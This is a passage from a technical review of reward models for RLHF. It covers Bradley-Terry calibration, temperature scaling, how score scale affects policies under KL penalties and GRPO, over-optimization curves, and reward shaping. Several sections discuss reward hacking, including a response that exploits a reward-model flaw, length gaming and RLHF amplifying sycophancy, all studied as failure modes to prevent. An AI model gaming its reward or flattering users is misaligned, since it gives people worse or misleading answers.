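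The paper's method, PRISM, applies the Bradley-Terry loss to pairs of possible next steps, one correct and one incorrect, that follow the same partial solution. To get more pairs, PRISM treats later steps from the solution as incorrect next steps, since they would come too early. It introduces the pairs in order of difficulty. The table shows results on PRMBench, a benchmark of step-by-step reasoning, for a model that starts from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

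| Training | Incorrect steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | PRMBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.3% | 4.3% | 65.5 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 examples | 61.1% | 7.1% | 67.0 |
| Pairwise loss, 12,000 examples, ordered by difficulty | 60.6% | 7.2% | 67.3 |
| Pointwise loss, 132,000 examples including added data | 67.0% | 6.0% | 65.6 |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% | 68.0 |

The last two rows are the closest comparison. Both methods use the added data, but PRISM also orders the pairs by difficulty. In the smaller runs, ordering cut the acceptance rate for incorrect steps by only half a point, so the loss probably accounts for most of the 20-point difference.

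A shift in the level of the scores could produce part of this result. A model that lowers all its scores will accept fewer incorrect steps at a fixed threshold and reject more correct ones, as in the table. Agrawal and colleagues therefore varied the threshold, and PRISM had a better trade-off between the two errors than the original model. They didn't report the same comparison with the pointwise model trained on the added data. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters reached 42.5% accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when trained with PRISM, against 31.2% when trained with the original model. The policy trained with PRISM was slightly less accurate on two of the other five benchmarks, and this test also didn't include a policy trained with the pointwise alternative.

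## How well calibrated pairwise-trained scores turn out to be

In theory, log loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often people prefer each response, but real reward models may fall well short of that. To measure the gap, researchers compare the probabilities with one of three targets: the share of people who prefer a response, single votes on held-out pairs, or answers verified as correct. A model that matches one of these targets may not match the others.

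### Three targets

Testing calibration against vote shares requires many votes per pair. Halpern and colleagues tested their ensembles this way, but few datasets have enough votes. Even the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores may not match vote shares when preferences depend on something the model can't observe, such as which group an annotator belongs to. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that, in this case, the best-fitting scores rank responses by their average probability of winning if pairs are drawn uniformly. The proof covers only the order, so the gaps between scores can still imply the wrong vote shares.

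Single votes are easier to collect than repeated votes on the same pair, because ordinary preference data already contain them. But with one vote per pair, researchers can check calibration only across bins of pairs with similar predicted confidence, and errors on individual pairs may cancel out within a bin.

A test of verified correctness compares a model's scores with known right answers instead of votes. Suppose that 70% of people prefer a fluent wrong answer to a clumsy right one. A model that gives the fluent answer a 70% chance of being preferred is calibrated to votes, but it favors the wrong answer. A model that predicts votes well can also look underconfident on a benchmark full of obvious mistakes and overconfident on one full of wrong answers that seem right.

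### Anthropic's curves and a later test

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known early measurement, which used one vote per pair, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They trained reward models on crowdworkers' choices between two responses, then plotted accuracy on held-out pairs against the gap between the scores. They compared this curve with the sigmoid of the gap, without rescaling the gaps. Models trained only on helpfulness data followed the sigmoid very closely. Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning the higher-scoring response won more often than the gap implied.

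Training on hard labels therefore doesn't always inflate the gaps, which fits the earlier argument about a single pass over the data. But the held-out pairs came from the same collection as the training pairs, so the curves don't show how well calibrated the models would be on responses from other sources.

Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, used the preference data that Anthropic released with that work and a much smaller text encoder. They sorted predictions into ten bins and fitted a straight line to the observed frequencies:

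observed frequency = slope × predicted probability + bias

A calibrated model has a slope of 1 and a bias of 0, and a slope above 1 indicates underconfidence. They fitted a separate line for each group of pairs that reflected a different human value. Their simplest baseline keeps only majority labels, but each pair in this dataset has one vote, so the baseline amounts to the plain pairwise loss. Its average slope was 1.13 and its average bias was −0.07, so the average line gives 83% where the baseline predicted 80%. This is again slight underconfidence, though the baseline ordered only 61% of pairs correctly.

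### Reward models on a four-way test

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration for predictions about rankings of any length. For pairs, this definition is essentially pairwise calibration. A "top-1" version applies the same idea to the probability that a response is the best of a set. The paper proves that neither version guarantees the other.

They used the top-1 version to test Bradley-Terry reward models from the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench. Each prompt they used has one correct response and three incorrect ones, so the target is verified correctness. The natural extension of the Bradley-Terry model to four responses, called the Plackett–Luce model, gives

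P(response i is best) = exp(s_i) / sum over all four of exp(s_j)

where s_i is the score of response i. Thies and colleagues pooled the four probabilities for every prompt, sorted them into ten bins of equal width and computed the ECE.

Their appendix prints this formula without the exponentials, dividing each raw score by the sum of the scores. With scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1, that gives the first response 50% instead of 71%. Adding 10 to every score lowers that 50% to 28%, though the two sets of scores are equivalent under the Bradley-Terry model. If Thies and colleagues computed the probabilities this way, the resulting errors are hard to interpret. The omission may just be a notation slip, since they mention elsewhere that networks often output the logarithms of the strengths.

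Thies and colleagues chart the errors of only the ten best-calibrated models, which gives little indication of a typical model's error. Models with lower errors tended to have higher leaderboard scores. This correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic responses, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that correctness is a matter of degree in the first two categories, while a small mistake in the other two can ruin a response.

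Accuracy and calibration would be somewhat correlated even if more accurate models were no better at judging their own uncertainty. Suppose a model always gives its favorite of four responses 97% and the other three 1% each. The pooled ECE is 8.5 points if the favorite is correct 80% of the time, but only 3.5 points if it is correct 90% of the time. Pooling also makes errors look smaller, since the favorite's score in the 80% case is off by 17 points. A model that gave all four responses equal scores would have an ECE of zero.

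Another experiment by Thies and colleagues shows more directly that giving every item a single score can harm calibration. They used people's rankings of 15 films and of six German political parties. Training a separate classifier for each pair of items and then correcting its probabilities produced the best-calibrated pairwise predictions. When they fitted one Bradley-Terry strength per item to reproduce those predictions as closely as possible, the resulting predictions were poorly calibrated. The data and classifiers were the same, so the conversion to single strengths must have caused the poor calibration. The datasets are small, with 602 and 170 rankings, and neither contains written responses. But reward models are also restricted to one score per item when groups of annotators disagree.

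### Two ordinal models and their baselines

Two papers from 2026 report low calibration errors for ordinal reward models. Neither shows that the pairwise loss does worse.

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models without preference pairs. A language model sorted users' reactions to about 186,000 chatbot responses into four levels of satisfaction. The reward models learned to predict the probability that a response would exceed each of the first three levels. A response's score is 1 plus the sum of those probabilities, so it lies between 1 and 4.

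The gaps between such scores are much too small to be log-odds. On the normal pairs of RM-Bench, about half the gaps were above 0.2, and in those pairs the higher-scoring response was correct 87% of the time. If the gaps were log-odds, a gap of 0.2 would imply a 55% chance of being correct, and a gap of 1 only 73%. Peng and colleagues therefore fitted a curve of the form σ(a × gap + b) to half the pairs and measured the ECE on the other half. The ECE was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, which Hong and colleagues used as their judge.

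The low error shows that a single curve can convert these gaps into accuracy on similar pairs, but not that the original gaps were calibrated. The comparison with ArmoRM doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the two models also had different training data and started from different language models. ArmoRM learned ratings by regression and used pairs to learn how to combine them, so it isn't a plain Bradley-Terry model. Peng and colleagues also don't specify whether they fitted a separate curve for ArmoRM.

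*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also uses a rating scale but trains on pairs. Its model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The probability that the chosen response wins is the chance that its rating, drawn at random from these probabilities, is higher than the rejected response's. The loss is minus the logarithm of that chance. A second version, called RgFT, adds labels that describe each response as bad, normal or good. The paper measures ECE on RewardBench:

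| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | apparently none as a reward model | 69.56% | 26.72% |
| OPRM-32B | preference pairs | 81.04% | 10.62% |
| OPRM-RgFT-32B | preference pairs and quality labels | 90.90% | 5.18% |

The baseline shares its name with the general-purpose language model from which the other two were trained. The paper also includes a Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size, BTRM-32B, but leaves it out of this comparison. The baseline therefore appears to be a model that was not trained to judge. If so, the drop in error from 26.72% to 10.62% came from training on pairs.

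The researchers also measured calibration against quality labels, not preferences. They grouped the ratings into bad, normal and good and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. RgFT trains on labels of the same three kinds, which gives it an advantage on this test. Most of its improvement over the baseline may also come from higher accuracy rather than lower confidence. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That sum is about 96% for both models, so they may be equally confident.

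### Averaging over several reward models

A model may also be overconfident because it was trained on too few comparisons to determine the right scores. Bayesian methods deal with this by keeping many plausible reward models and averaging their predictions. If one plausible model gives a pair a gap of 0 and another gives it a gap of 4, their probabilities are 50% and 98%, which average to 74%. Averaging the gaps first would give a gap of 2 and a probability of 88%.

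In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared five such methods on simulated robot tasks, where the program chooses which comparisons to request. The reward models were small networks trained on 60 comparisons. The researchers drew the labels from a Bradley-Terry model with known rewards, so its assumptions held exactly. Their own method, which tracks uncertainty in a few directions among the network's weights, had the lowest ECE. It came second to an ensemble of separately trained networks on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

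Zhou and Biyik measured calibration on one task with three runs per method, so close rankings are unreliable. All five methods used the Bradley-Terry likelihood, so the comparison tests how they handle uncertainty about the weights, not the pairwise objective itself. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from several human annotators instead, none of the methods predicted held-out preferences well, which they attribute to differences between the annotators' preferences.

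### Fitting a temperature

A developer can also correct the size of the gaps after training. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of such corrections, describes temperature scaling as probably the most widely used. Temperature scaling replaces σ(gap) with σ(gap / T), where T is the value that gives the lowest log loss on held-out pairs. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a T below 1 raises it.

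Suppose a developer has 600 held-out pairs, with 200 at each of three gaps:

| Gap | Wins for the higher-scoring response | Confidence before | Confidence with T = 2.23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 of 200 (60%) | 73% | 61% |
| 2 | 146 of 200 (73%) | 88% | 71% |
| 4 | 170 of 200 (85%) | 98% | 86% |

To find T, she sets the slope of the log loss to zero. With equal numbers of pairs at each gap, this gives

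1 × (0.60 − σ(1/T)) + 2 × (0.73 − σ(2/T)) + 4 × (0.85 − σ(4/T)) = 0

The solution is T = 2.23. The ECE on these pairs falls from about 14 points to about 1, and the log loss falls from 0.67 to 0.56. Accuracy stays at 73%. She should then check the result on other pairs, because she fitted T to these.

Platt scaling adds a second parameter to temperature scaling and computes the probability as σ(a × gap + b). *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) fits both a and b by minimizing held-out log loss. In the example, a = 0.44 and b = 0.02, which is almost the same as temperature scaling, where a = 1/2.23 ≈ 0.45 and b = 0.

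The extra number, b, has no natural meaning for a pair of responses. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the gap, so a probability of 70% should become 30%, but the formula gives this result only if b is zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, counts every pair in both orders when it computes ECE. Fitting Platt scaling to pairs counted this way would make b zero automatically.

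If the errors don't follow a sigmoid, a developer can use isotonic regression. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes it for models that score steps of reasoning. The method fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises, and sets its value in each range of scores to the success rate observed there. It can correct more complicated errors than a single temperature can, but it needs enough data in each range.

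### One temperature for many kinds of pair

All these methods convert a given gap into the same probability wherever it occurs. Suppose that a gap of 2 means a 60% chance of winning in casual chat and a 90% chance in programming, and that half the pairs come from each. The overall rate is 75%, so the best single temperature is 1.82:

| Subject | Observed wins | Confidence before | Confidence after | Temperature needed |
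|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 60% | 88% | 75% | 4.93 |
| Programming | 90% | 88% | 75% | 0.91 |

The overall ECE is now zero, but both subjects are 15 points off. Programming was only 2 points off before the correction. A separate temperature for each subject would fix this example if each subject had enough held-out votes. With only 100 pairs at a true rate of 75%, the observed rate has a standard error of more than 4 points. A separate temperature for each prompt can't be estimated reliably when each prompt has one pair with one vote.

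Dividing scores by a positive temperature cannot calibrate a reward model on pairs where it picks the better response less than half the time. Peng and colleagues list RM-Bench results for the 27-billion-parameter reward model that Liu and colleagues trained with the plain pairwise loss. Its accuracy was 88.9% on easy pairs but only 42.1% on hard pairs, where the worse response has the more elaborate style. The model's confidence in the higher-scoring response is never below 50%, so on hard pairs it is overconfident by at least 7.9 percentage points at any positive temperature.

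Parappan and Henao's results show similar differences between groups of pairs. The baseline's slopes had a mean of 1.13 and a standard deviation of 0.15 across the value groups. A single temperature for all groups could bring the mean closer to 1 but would leave most of the variation. Their model learns a separate temperature for each group during training, and its slopes had a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.06. However, it also learns a vector for each group that can change the scores themselves, so the temperatures may not account for all of the improvement. Some of the variation in both models' slopes may be sampling noise.

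A single correction can still work well when most groups err in the same direction. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* cites recent experiments in which temperature and Platt scaling were competitive with more complex methods for calibrating many groups at once. If a reward model is overconfident on every subject, a temperature somewhat above 1 improves its calibration on all of them.

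### When the policy's outputs change

A temperature fitted before reinforcement learning may stop working as the policy changes. Suppose the score gap is the sum of the true log-odds and an independent error, both normally distributed with variance 1 across pairs of the first policy's responses. On average, half of any gap then comes from the true log-odds, so a gap of 2 corresponds to average log-odds of 1, and the higher-scoring response wins about 71% of the time.

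Now suppose training makes the policy's responses more similar in quality, and the variance of the true log-odds falls to 0.25 while the variance of the error stays at 1. On average, only a fifth of a score gap now reflects a true difference in log-odds. A gap of 2 corresponds to average log-odds of 0.4, or a win rate of about 60%, but the old temperature still converts it to about 71%, even though the reward model hasn't changed. To correct this, the developer would need new votes on the current policy's responses, and she might need to collect them repeatedly during training.

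Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of this failure in a language-model reward model. The closest evidence concerns how reward models rank responses. Hong and colleagues found that reward models agreed less with the "true" preferences when the responses came from new language models. If accuracy fell while confidence stayed the same, a model would become more overconfident, but they didn't report calibration.

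### Separating the loss from the data

Bai and colleagues' curves show that pairwise training can produce well-calibrated score gaps, but they cover only one loss, so they can't show whether another would do better. A fair test of the pairwise objective would train the same starting model on the same pairs with different losses, then compare each model's score gaps with repeated human votes on new pairs.

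*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* includes a controlled comparison of losses. Replacing its ordinal loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. The paper reports no calibration error for that experiment. Kim and colleagues' test of MMPO also kept the data and starting model fixed, but it measured the calibration of policies, not of separate reward models.

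Another approach is to compare the same model before and after pairwise training. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* does this for language models that forecast events in a physics simulator. As its title indicates, Bradley-Terry training can make a model's accurate probabilities less accurate. A simulator can supply the true probability of an event, which is much harder to obtain for human preferences. But a result about forecasting physical events may not carry over to networks that score written responses.

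## Whether the size of scores matters to a policy trained on them

Unlike best-of-n sampling, reinforcement learning uses the values of the scores as well as their order. How much the size of the scores matters depends largely on the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near its reference model and on how the training algorithm normalizes them.

### The best policy for a given set of scores

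Azar and colleagues' objection to DPO relied on the best policy for the usual objective, which *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) states in its standard form: the average score minus β times the KL divergence of π from π_ref. A short derivation shows where that policy comes from. For a single prompt, let r(y) be the score of response y. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own responses, so the objective is the average of

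r(y) − β × log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Now define another distribution over responses,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. Solving this for r(y) and substituting it into the objective gives

objective = β × log Z − β × KL divergence of π from π*

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

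Adding a constant c to every score for a prompt multiplies each exp(r(y)/β), and therefore Z, by exp(c/β). The factor cancels, so adding c doesn't change the best policy, even if c differs from prompt to prompt. The scale of the scores does affect the policy, because they enter the formula only as r(y)/β. Tripling every score is the same as dividing β by three. The table shows this for two responses that are equally likely under the reference model.

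| Gap | β | Odds in favor of the higher-scoring response | Its probability | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 403 to 1 | 99.8% | 0.68 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 0.33 |

A developer who tunes β by trial and error would correct for inflated scores without needing to know they were inflated. DPO combines the weight on the KL penalty and the scale of the annotators' noise in one constant from the start. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that this constant, β, equals λ/s, where λ is the penalty weight and s is the noise scale, the temperature T in the Bradley-Terry formula. A β of 0.1 could mean a penalty weight of 0.1 with a noise scale of 1, or a weight of 0.2 with a scale of 2.

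Retuning β can't correct a scale that differs between prompts. Suppose the gap should be 1 on two prompts, but the reward model gives 1 on the first and 3 on the second. With β = 0.5, the policy picks the better response 88% of the time on the first prompt and 99.8% on the second. Raising β to 1.5 brings the second down to 88% but lowers the first to 66%. Differences like this are likely, because gaps grow faster for some pairs than for others during reward-model training.

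A larger scale also strengthens the effect of any bias in the scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that if an unwanted trait is overrepresented among high-scoring responses, optimizing harder makes it more common. Suppose 20% of the reference model's responses flatter the user, and flattery adds 1 to an otherwise constant score. With β = 1, the best policy flatters 40% of the time. If all the scores triple, it flatters 83% of the time.

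The formula describes only where training would end, and two runs with the same endpoint can turn out differently. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) examines reference resets, in which the trained policy periodically becomes the new reference model. After k rounds, the best policy is proportional to the original π_ref(y) × exp(k × r(y)/β), which is equivalent to multiplying every score by k or dividing β by k. In experiments, resets and a lower β affected the learned score equivalently, but resets achieved a significantly higher true reward, which the formula can't explain.

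### Algorithms that divide by the spread

Researchers who care only about order can reply that many training algorithms remove the scale anyway. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, generates a group of responses to each prompt and computes an advantage for each one:

advantage = (score − group's mean score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

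The algorithm makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Tripling all the scores triples both the numerator and the denominator of each advantage, so the advantages don't change. Each group contains responses to one prompt, so the division also removes differences in scale between prompts, which no single β can do.

As Lambert notes, the standard version of GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The algorithm therefore weighs the penalty against standardized scores, whatever their original units. If it subtracted the penalty from the scores before standardizing them, the ratio of the scores' scale to β would matter again.

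Standardizing doesn't remove everything except the order. The next table shows three invented groups of four responses, each ranked the same way.

| Scores in the group | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0, 1, 2, 10 | −0.82, −0.57, −0.32, 1.70 |

In the third group, one outlier has turned the second-best response's advantage from positive to negative, so training makes that response less likely. In the second group, if the four responses are equally good and the differences of 0.01 are errors, the policy learns from those errors as strongly as it learns from the real differences in the first group.

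*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates this magnification for rewards of 0 or 1. When only one response in a group differs from the rest, dividing by the standard deviation increases the advantages nearly threefold in a group of eight and about tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. In a group of eight that splits 7 to 1, the odd response out has an advantage of 2.65 in size and the other seven have advantages of 0.38, compared with 1 for every response in an even split. *What Broke & Why* (2026) concludes that almost unanimous groups get larger advantages than evenly split ones, but this is true only of the odd response out. The squared advantage, averaged over the group, is 1 in both cases. The division therefore gives nearly decided prompts about as much influence as contested ones, instead of much less. Scores from a reward model can lie much closer together than 0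 and 1, so the magnification can be far greater than tenfold.

A variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division to avoid this. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, shows that without the division, the method is the same as RLOO apart from a constant factor. With four responses per prompt, RLOO's advantages are 4/3 as large. Hong and colleagues used RLOO to test their penalty on batch averages. Dr. GRPO and RLOO both remove the level of the scores but keep their scale, so the reply in defense of the order view applies to GRPO but not to them.

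The optimizer may also cancel the effect of multiplying all scores by a constant. Gao, Schulman and Hilton argue in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that rescaling scores would probably have made no difference to their reinforcement learning, because Adam adjusts for the size of the gradient. This is plausible for their runs, nearly all of which had no KL penalty. With a penalty, tripling the scores would triple the reward's gradient but not the penalty's, and Adam can't restore the balance between them because it receives only their sum.

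### Why a wider spread can help

A small scale can also be a problem, because a policy may learn very slowly if its responses all score about the same. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this through reward variance, the variance of the scores among the responses that a policy would write to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such responses. It depends on the policy as well as the reward model, and tripling all the scores multiplies it by nine.

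Their main theorem gives a lower bound on training time. To raise the average of any reward by a fixed amount, including the true reward, training needs at least

constant × (average reward variance at the start) to the power −1/3

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the bound is ten times higher. This is because training moves probability from below-average responses to above-average ones, and it does so slowly when all the likely responses score nearly the same. Razin and colleagues also prove that a gradient that starts small can't grow quickly. Their analysis assumes exact gradients and very small steps. They say its implications extend to GRPO, although GRPO's division should offset at least part of the effect.

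An accurate reward model can still produce scores with low variance, ranking every response correctly but giving almost the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write. Another model could get nearly every pair wrong but score one good response far above the rest. In a simplified setting where each response has its own adjustable logit, Razin and colleagues prove that training with the first model can be arbitrarily slow to improve the policy, while training with the second is fast. They stress that training with accurate reward models isn't necessarily slow, since at almost any level of accuracy some models improve the policy quickly and others slowly.

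To test the theory, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts. ArmoRM supplied the true reward. They trained five reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy, and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. The table omits two of the five trained models.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
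|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half the pairs from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed model was perfectly accurate, but training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on a learned reward model could raise the true reward faster than training on ArmoRM itself. In longer runs, the true reward leveled off sooner with the learned models, and it sometimes fell. After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the score used for training and at 0.83 with the rise in the true reward.

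These correlations are imprecise because there are so few reward models. The trained models with higher variance were also more accurate on the policy's own responses, which could explain part of their advantage. The comparison between ArmoRM and its compressed version is cleaner, because both rank responses in the same order and differ only in the gaps between scores. It contradicts the claim that only the order of scores matters, at least for RLOO and a limited amount of training.

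Rescaling the scores isn't enough to fix low variance, however. Razin and colleagues normalized the reward models to a common scale before comparing them, and they report that multiplying the rewards by a constant didn't alter the trends in preliminary experiments, though they give no figures for these. They point out that training estimates the gradient from a sample of responses, so noise can dominate the estimate when the true gradient is tiny. Multiplying the scores amplifies the noise along with the gradient.

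High variance in a reward model's scores isn't enough to train a policy well, either. Another experiment used four public reward models to train several policies. The model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score. The true reward didn't rise as much because the model was inaccurate. The most effective of the four reward models differed between policies.

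### Over-optimization curves

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI made the best-known measurements of what happens when training against a reward model continues for too long. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with three million to three billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the policy's responses.

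The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With D as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the curves well:

best-of-n: gold score = D × (a − b × D)

reinforcement learning: gold score = D × (a − b × log D)

The constants a and b, which differ between the two methods, describe the initial gain and how quickly it erodes. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at D = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at D = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times what it was at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at D = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to experiments with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it correctly predicted results with 60,000.

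Larger proxy reward models and more training data led to higher gold scores. A larger policy gained less from training but didn't over-optimize more. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), later work found the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model.

Doubling or tripling a proxy's scores doesn't change which response best-of-n picks, so inflated gaps between scores can't have caused the gold score to decline in the best-of-n curves. The proxies must have ranked some bad responses highest.

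The effect of the KL penalty supports the same conclusion. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* credits the penalty with preventing over-optimization and cites Gao and colleagues, whose result is weaker. When they varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty therefore worked like stopping earlier, which kept the policy from going past the peak gold score but didn't raise that peak. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings. Changing the scale of the scores has the same effect on the best policy as changing β, so if the result holds generally, scale affects how far the policy moves but not the gold score it gets at a given distance.

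Gao and colleagues also consider what kind of error could produce this curve. Independent, normally distributed errors, like those in the earlier example of a changing policy, can't explain the decline in true quality. With such errors, the score exaggerates every improvement by the same factor, but average true quality never falls as the score rises. They attribute most of the decline to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data, such as very long ones that the proxy still rewards for their length.

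### Wrong scores at the top

Changing β can undo some of the harm but not all of it, as an invented example shows. A prompt has a good response that scores 1, a mediocre one that scores 0, and a worthless one that scores 6 because it exploits a flaw in the reward model. The worthless response is very rare under the reference model. The table gives the best policy for different values of β.

| | Good | Mediocre | Worthless |
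|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.1% |
| β = 0.5 | 2.2% | 0.3% | 97.5% |
| β = 1 | 60.1% | 22.1% | 17.8% |
| β = 2 | 61.3% | 37.2% | 1.5% |
| β = 4 | 56.0% | 43.6% | 0.4% |
| β = 0.5, scores capped at 1 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |

If the reward model tripled all three scores, the developer could triple β and get the same policies. But no value of β makes the good response more than about 64% likely. With a small β, the policy mostly produces the worthless response. A large β makes that response rare but also loses most of the improvement from mediocre to good. Capping the scores at 1 avoids this tradeoff. The worthless response still gets too high a score, but it no longer outscores the good one, so it stays rare.

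A cap on scores changes the relative size of the gaps between them, which β can't do. But the developer has to choose the cap, and because score levels differ between prompts, the same cap could be too low for one prompt and too high to have any effect on another.

### Reshaping the scores

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, set the limit separately for each prompt by comparing every response with a reference response. They replace the score r with

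reward = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of the reference response. They derive this from a goal stated in probabilities. Call a response good if people would prefer it to the reference response, and suppose the ideal policy is proportional to

π_ref(y) × (probability that y is good) to the power 1/β

The KL-penalized objective produces this policy only if the reward is the logarithm of that probability. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that logarithm is the formula above. Subtracting r_ref also cancels the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores, which would otherwise affect the result of any nonlinear transformation.

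Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. Their raw scores differ by 2.3, so with β = 1 the best policy multiplies the odds of the second over the first by 10. With the transformed reward, it multiplies them by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart.

They tested the transformation on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on scores from a reward model with 220 million parameters, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. For helpfulness, r_ref was an estimate of the 85th percentile of scores for the initial policy's responses to the prompt. For harmlessness, it was the score of a stock refusal. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model and a larger version of PaLM 2.

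Wang and colleagues trained policies with many values of β and compared them at equal KL divergence. At every level of divergence, the policies trained on transformed rewards won more often, according to both judges. Changing β has the same effect as rescaling the rewards, so this comparison largely rules out scale alone as the explanation. The transformed rewards also made the policy less likely to use two shortcuts, writing lists and telling users to consult a professional. Subtracting r_ref without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference, as expected from the formula for the best policy. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting r_ref hurt performance.

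Scale also matters when a developer adds scores from several reward models, since a model with wider gaps between its scores dominates the sum. Even when the scales match, one very high score can offset a low one. Suppose response A beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while response B beats it 45% and 99% of the time. The sums of their log-odds are equal. Adding transformed rewards instead is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for A and 0.45 for B. This ranks A above B instead of tying them, and Wang and colleagues found that it improved best-of-n sampling as well as reinforcement learning.

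The log-sigmoid transformation makes calibration more important. If scores are three times too large, a developer who uses them untransformed can correct the error by tripling β. With the log-sigmoid, the same error makes a response that should beat the reference 73% of the time appear to beat it 95% of the time. The reward then flattens too early, and no choice of β restores its shape.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the probability itself instead of its logarithm. Their method, preference as reward (PAR), averages over M reference responses from the initial policy:

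reward = average over m of σ(r − r_m)

The two transformations behave alike for very good responses but differently for bad ones. The slope in the table is how much the reward rises per unit of score.

| Score minus reference score | Log-sigmoid reward | Slope | PAR reward | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −3.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
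| 6 | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The log-sigmoid keeps pushing the policy to improve its worst responses, while PAR's reward always lies between 0 and 1. Fu and colleagues want this bound partly because PPO also trains a critic, a second network that predicts future rewards. Very large rewards make the critic's squared-error loss unstable, and the instability spreads to the policy.

They compared PAR with other methods by training Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 UltraFeedback examples. The length-adjusted win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2.0, where DeepSeek-V3 judged each policy against the model from before reinforcement learning.

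| Reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Standardized with running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled with running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
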